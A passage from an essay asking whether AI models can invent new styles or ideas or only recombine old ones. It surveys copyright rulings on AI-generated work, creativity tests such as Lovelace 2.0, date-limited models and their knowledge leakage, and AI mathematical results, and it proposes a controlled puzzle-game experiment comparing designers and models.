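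Simon hopes for a time when people can recognise an artist's style from the work alone. Heer's impression suggests that Freeman may already meet that standard, but Heer knew whose work he was looking at. To test this, judges who had seen only the photocopier collages could try to pick out Freeman's new pictures from other artists' AI work.

### Where the law draws the line

In *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884), a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde argued that a photograph is a mechanical reproduction without an author. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. It left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken without such choices, would qualify for copyright.

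The US Copyright Office applied similar reasoning to generated work in January 2025, in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. It concluded that with current tools, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Revising a prompt many times doesn't help, because the office regards each revision as another roll of the dice. But people can hold copyright in what they contribute, such as a drawing that remains visible in the result or a creative arrangement of generated pieces.

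Around the same time, the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture that Kent Keirsey assembled by regenerating one selected area after another. The registration covered his selection and arrangement of the generated parts, but not the parts themselves. Freeman's method is similar enough that he could probably make the same claim in the United States.

Two lawsuits have tested the rule. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author, and the Supreme Court later declined to take up the case. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author, so the ruling doesn't say how much a person has to do. Jason Allen's case is closer to that question. He says he wrote at least 624 prompts for *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, and he sued in 2024 after the office refused to register it. (The lawsuits over training data raise a separate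 question, whether developers may copy works to train their models.)

None of this settles whether a work is artistically new, because copyright law requires little of a work for it to count as "original". The Supreme Court explained in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. It doesn't have to be novel. In 1936, Judge Learned Hand wrote that someone who had never come across Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* but happened to write the same poem would be its author and could copyright it.

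Copyright law requires something closer to what Boden calls psychological creativity than to historical creativity. A dull holiday photograph can easily qualify, while a picture unlike anything before it would have no copyright in the United States if a model had made it without a human author.

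## Tests that could tell invention from recombination

A clever mixture and a new style can look the same in a single work. Someone who saw Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* in 1907 could have described it fairly accurately as a mixture of Cézanne, Iberian sculpture and African masks. Cubism became recognisable as a style over the next few years, as Picasso and Georges Braque painted guitars, bottles and portraits of art dealers in a related way. One striking output is therefore weak evidence for either side. A useful test has to measure something on which the two sides predict different results.

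If models only recombine, a thorough search should find every substantial part of an output in earlier work, and a model should never arrive at a style it hasn't seen. If models can invent, some outputs should contain a part that no search finds and that other people can build on. Critics make no real prediction if they can keep dividing a work into smaller parts after seeing it, as people can with Duchamp's *Fountain*, so both sides have to agree beforehand how large a part must be to count.

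A decisive test needs four things:

- **A known body of earlier work.** Without one, "new" only means new to the judge.
- **A human baseline with equal effort.** If people seldom produce anything new under the same conditions, a model's failure means little.
- **Many outputs.** A single success may be luck, and a single failure may be bad luck.
- **A criterion fixed beforehand.** Otherwise each side can choose whichever measure suits the result.

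Most experiments so far lack at least one of these. GAVEL's search for board games had a catalogue, many outputs and a fixed criterion, but no people attempted the same task.

### Lovelace's objection and its successors

In 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing replied in 1950 that computers often surprised him. Surprise is weak evidence that a computer has originated something, because a program can surprise its author by having consequences the author never worked out.

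Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned the objection into the Lovelace test in 2001. A program passes if it can repeatedly produce something that its designers can't explain, even when they have time to study its design and data. This was a strict standard for handwritten programs, but it is hard to apply to neural networks. Nobody can trace exactly how billions of numbers produce a particular limerick, so even a bad limerick might pass, but nothing would pass if a general account of training and sampling counted as an explanation.

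Mark Riedl proposed a more practical version, Lovelace 2.0, in 2014. A judge names a type of work and adds requirements, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with help from a talking cat. The program's score depends on how many such challenges it passes. Current language models can meet long lists of requirements like these, but the judge supplies the elements and the program combines them, which critics already accept that models can do.

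In 2017, Ahmed Elgammal and colleagues tried to train a system to depart from known styles. Their creative adversarial network (CAN) consisted of two neural networks. One generated pictures, and the other evaluated them after training on about 80,000 paintings in 25 styles. Training rewarded the first network for pictures that the second classified as art but couldn't assign to any one style. The ideal picture would get a probability of 4% for each style.

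People thought a human had made CAN's pictures 53% of the time, compared with 41% for works from the 2016 Art Basel fair and 85% for Abstract Expressionist paintings. So the pictures were plausible as art, but this doesn't show whether CAN invented a style or recombined old ones. Its training goal doesn't distinguish the two either, because a picture in a new style and an even blend of the 25 old styles could both score 4% for every old style.

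The essayist Gwern Branwen suggests more than twenty automated tests in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*. The most relevant is the "Style Laboratory":

1. Each model writes a short story from the same premise.
2. Each model also writes a description of a new style.
3. Every model rewrites the story in every other model's style.
4. The winning description is the one that changes the stories most, on average, across all the models.

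The third step is clever because it checks whether others can use the style. But the scoring rewards any large change, so an instruction to write every sentence backwards would score very well. An accurate description of Hemingway's prose with the name removed might also score well, because the test doesn't compare the style with earlier writing.

Gwern wants fully automated tests, partly because paid human raters increasingly use AI themselves, and considers human baselines "potentially irrelevant". Such baselines may be unnecessary for ranking models against each other, but they are essential for judging whether a model's failure to invent is unusual.

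### Models that stop at a date

A date-limited model learns only from works published before a chosen year, so later ideas should be new to it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and testing whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Telling an ordinary model to ignore later knowledge is not enough. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and others in which models recalled economic figures even when told to respect a historical cutoff.

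Several teams have tried to build suitable models. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, and gave it physical observations that the old theories couldn't explain. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily about a *Nature* feature, reports that the model once suggested light would break up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It usually failed, and often imitated the language of old physics without connecting the observations.

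Even the answer about pulses is hard to interpret. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the published description of the version Hla built the physics models on, the training data included physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that energy comes in fixed amounts, so those texts could have included his idea. A description of another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, says the standard model's data included some text from after 1900, and presents a stricter alternative. Hla's prompts also contained the thought experiment about a lift that later became important to general relativity, and thinking of that experiment was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

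The largest such project, talkie, is a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest asking it for inventions made soon after that date, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter of 1935 and Chester Carlson's photocopying process of 1942. They do not yet report results from that test.

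They did test whether talkie could write programs in Python, a language created decades after its training cutoff. They showed it some example programs and allowed 100 attempts at each new problem. All of its correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best one, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The edit changed only one character, but the model had to work out that subtraction undoes addition in a notation that wasn't in its training data, so this is a modest case of going beyond that data.

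Later knowledge leaked into talkie too. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-parameter version has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Some of this can enter through the training text, since old books often have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. It can also enter in post-training, where Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, after which one version responded in listicles.

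In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in five date-limited models, including their own TypewriterLM. They asked each model about 1,744 historical events from before and after its cutoff. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, even if it got the year wrong.

| Model | Last year of training text | Correct, events before cutoff | Correct, events after cutoff |
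|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Even leaks this small can matter, because one leaked physics article could ruin a test about relativity. Talkie's 0.9% amounts to about nine events. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes in long-running series. The library catalogue had dated each volume by the year its series began.

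The models with the least leakage have also learned almost nothing about the time before their training cutoff (third column), which is a worse problem. All the models are also weak by current standards. On a set of easy school science questions where guessing would score about 25%, talkie got 56% right, while a modern model less than a third of its size got 77%. A model that struggles with school science won't find general relativity, even if models can invent in principle. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far behind today's best, so for now a failed test wouldn't show that models can't invent, though a success would be evidence that they can.

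These models do show how a system responds when asked about things outside its training data. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explained the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of Zhou dynasty ritual jade. The answers were grammatical but entirely wrong. They look like pure recombination, although a Qing official asked about Bitcoin without any explanation of the word wouldn't have done much better.

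### Disguises and invented worlds

Researchers can also use a capable modern model and disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewrites landmark discoveries as puzzles without their usual terminology, so that the model has to work out the solution instead of recognising it.

One small experiment suggests that disguising a historical example affects how well a model does. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters two rival explanations of a finding and asked which one reinterpreted the old theory. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials when they left the names in, and in 48% when they replaced every name. Guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the model behaved as though it was recalling the history. But names also helped in two of the five episodes that were invented (83% against 25%), which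 the model can't have read about. Some of the drop therefore probably came from removing meaning along with the names.

An AI system tested in an invented world cannot simply recall the answer. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes giving AI systems artificial worlds with hidden laws and checking whether the systems find simple theories. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues tried something like this with simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that their model produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

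*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert committee choose a historical breakthrough the system has not seen and assemble everything known before it. Having a committee choose makes it harder for developers to prepare for one famous answer.

All of these tests suit physics better than art. Nature limits which theories of gravity work, so a test can check whether a model finds the right one. Painting after 1906, however, could have developed in ways other than Cubism. A date-limited image model might invent a good style that no person ever thought of and still fail a test for Cubism. A model could also pass too easily, since anyone who looks through 10,000 generated pictures for something Cubist will probably find it.

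Decoys would help with the second mistake. Researchers could describe ten real styles from after the cutoff and ten plausible styles that never existed, then ask judges to look for all twenty in the outputs without telling them which are real. If the judges find the imaginary styles as often as the real ones, their matches aren't evidence that the model produced the real styles.

Excluding art from a model's training data is easier than excluding material from a particular period. *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023) reports a proof of concept in which a model created painting styles without having seen human art. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model that trained on largely art-free pictures and then learned to imitate an artist's style from a few examples. The researchers concede that photographs also contain aesthetic choices, such as framing and lighting.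 Both studies are evidence against the view that a model can produce only styles it has seen, but they don't show that any of the resulting styles was new to art history.

### Proofs and chess puzzles

Mathematics offers much clearer cases, because a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades has no solution in the training data to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on October 18, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day.

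The second case is a fast algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the links that connect every point in a network with the smallest total length. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that makes no random choices and whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted one for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically by GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified its work.

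Both results are new to history, so models can do more than return what people already know, but this doesn't show that the methods were new. A proof can establish a new theorem by combining known techniques, as many admired human proofs do. Mullainathan made this distinction about an earlier result, from May 2026, when an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to Zhang, Mullainathan called the disproof real conceptual progress that introduced some small new abstractions, but said it still drew together ideas from the existing literature.

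In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy argues for a stricter limit. Zahavy considers language models good at induction (finding patterns in data) and increasingly good at deduction (deriving consequences from premises), but "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises. The example is general relativity, because Einstein had too little data to find his premises by induction. Proofs of open conjectures don't refute this, since somebody else had stated the conjectures. But one historical case shows at most what Einstein needed, and can't establish the limits of a differently built system. Mullainathan's small new abstractions also suggest that proving a given statement can require some invention.

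Chess puzzles come a little closer to art, because a good one should be surprising and elegant as well as correct. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a model that had learned from existing puzzles and rewarded it for positions that had one solution, looked realistic, differed from one another and had a counter-intuitive winning move. A chess engine supplied the measurements. The share of counter-intuitive puzzles rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the existing collection. Human experts rated the best ones more creative than puzzles from books, though not quite equal to classic compositions.

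The engine could check whether a move worked, but the researchers had chosen to reward counter-intuitive moves. All the puzzles also obey the ordinary rules of chess, so in Boden's terms the generator was exploring.

Models do less well when the task is open-ended. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, averaged 65% against Epoch's standard.

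The two findings are compatible. A famous result is the best of many attempts, while Epoch reported averages. The spanning tree problem also had an exact goal, and a wrong attempt at a proof fails when someone checks it, whereas a research idea can pass every check and still be dull.

### When nobody sets the goal

Art is more like Epoch's tasks than like an open conjecture, because part of a painter's work is deciding what would count as a good painting. Ventura argues that current systems can't do this. On this view, a model's aesthetic standard is its training objective, so inventing a new standard would mean inventing a new objective, which only its developers do.

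That seems too strict. An agent can write down an unusual standard, such as "every level must become easier when the player does nothing", and then test its drafts against it without being retrained. It is harder to tell whether the standard is any good, because no program can evaluate paintings as reliably as a chess engine evaluates moves.

Success in mathematics should therefore carry over to some creative fields sooner than to others. Programs can already test puzzles and games, and designers can time people as they complete a task on a new interface and count their mistakes. These checks remove broken candidates, which makes a large search practical, but people still have to decide which of the rest are interesting. For painting and fiction, people must do nearly all of the checking, so a large search is slow and expensive.

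### Whether anyone copies it

Another test is whether later artists use an idea in their own work. Loren Brichter let users of the Twitter app Tweetie refresh a list by pulling it down, and other developers copied the gesture until it became ordinary. Such copying shows that an idea was distinct enough to recognise and useful in other people's work, which is much of what it means to start a style.

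The best documented case involving AI comes from Go. After AlphaGo and its successors appeared, professionals began to invade corners much earlier than their teachers had recommended. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They found that players made better moves, and more unprecedented ones, after superhuman programs appeared. *Yavalath*, a game designed by a program, inspired a small subgenre. Neither case involves a language model or an image generator, and the programs in both cases could test moves or games by playing them.

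The clearest example of uptake for generative AI is a recognisable style that ChatGPT introduced and people have evidently imitated. Gwern describes people whose writing looked like ChatGPT's but who insisted that they had written it themselves, having learned to write from the chatbot. In 2024, Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", had become more common in academic talks after its release. The example is awkward because critics complain about the sameness of this style, and because it spread through a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

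"Italian brainrot" was a 2025 fashion for AI-generated animals with mock-Italian names, such as a shark in trainers. Thousands of people made their own, and some characters ended up in popular Roblox games. Models generated the pictures, but people appear to have chosen the combinations and names, so this isn't a case of a model introducing a style by itself.

There is still no well-documented case of artists or game designers adopting a visual style or game mechanic that a generative model devised without a person describing it first. This is only weak evidence that models can't produce one, because styles take years to spread and designers who borrow an idea from a model have little reason to say so. A test that counts imitators also favours widely seen work, so a fair count would have to divide by audience size.

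### A test for puzzle games

Small puzzle games on a grid are a good subject for a full test. Their rules are short, many have public code, and a program can search for solutions. A team could run the test as follows:

1. **Catalogue.** Before anyone starts, the team freezes a catalogue of 5,000 published puzzle games and a description language that covers their rules.
2. **Makers.** It recruits 100 designers who have each published a puzzle game, and each makes two games. Four models from different developers make 50 games each, in separate sessions. That gives 200 games on each side.
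3. **Brief.** Everyone has to build five levels around one rule that no published game has. A designer gets two days per game, and a model gets computing time worth the designer's fee. Both may search the catalogue, test their games and revise them.
4. **Automatic check.** A solver confirms that every level has a solution and that at least three levels become impossible without the new rule. This removes decorative rules.
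5. **Search for earlier examples.** After the team has given all the games the same plain graphics, specialists spend two hours per game looking for an earlier use of its rule. They earn a bonus for each one they find.
6. **Judges.** Five experienced designers, who don't know who made what, play each remaining game. It passes if at least four want to play more levels.

The brief includes a direct request for novelty because a model that makes a familiar game by default may be able to make an unfamiliar one when asked. The team can also use the separate sessions and several games per designer to compare how much one model repeats itself with how much one person does.

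To check how often the specialists in step 5 miss an old rule, the team should mix in 40 disguised copies of obscure published games. If 150 of the 200 games on one side use old rules and the specialists miss one in ten, 15 old rules would pass as new, perhaps more than the number of real inventions. If the specialists miss four of the 40 copies, the team knows that roughly a tenth of old rules get through and can extend the search.

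For each game that passes, a programmer tries to write the new rule in the frozen description language in ten lines or fewer. If the programmer succeeds, the rule counts as a new combination of known parts; otherwise, it counts as needing a new part. Without a limit on length, almost any rule would count as a combination.

The team should publish two thresholds in advance. The first applies to all passing games together, where a gap between people and models counts only if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If people had 20 passing games, the gap would count only if the models had eight or fewer. With 200 games a side, the test has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 10% and 3%. The second threshold applies to rules that need a new part. Even people will seldom produce these, so the threshold could be three cases that also survive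 a three-month public search.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Models match people and reach the threshold for new parts | Models can invent puzzle rules, and the confinement claim fails for this field |
| Models match people overall, but only people reach the threshold for new parts | Models recombine well but seldom or never add to the vocabulary |
| Neither side reaches the threshold for new parts | Critics are asking for something people don't do in two days either |
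| Models fall well behind people overall | These models are worse at finding good new rules, even when asked |
| Models' passing games nearly all use the same rule | Models can be original but narrow |

If none of the models' 200 games needed a new part, the true rate at which they make such games would probably be below 1.5%, but it might not be zero. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts could still be useful to anyone who could easily find that one success.

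A second round could simulate how other designers take up new rules, without waiting years. The team would give 60 other designers a plain list of 12 rules, four from people, four from models and four from obscure published games, and ask each designer to build a game around one. If several designers chose the same rule and developed it in different ways, that rule would be starting to work as a style.

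The same plan would work for interfaces if the task were changed to something like choosing one photograph from 10,000 on a phone. The catalogue of rules would become a catalogue of known ways to interact with a screen, and timed trials with ordinary users would replace the solver. The judges would need a stricter standard of usefulness, because the unfamiliarity that people may enjoy in a puzzle is seldom welcome in a menu.
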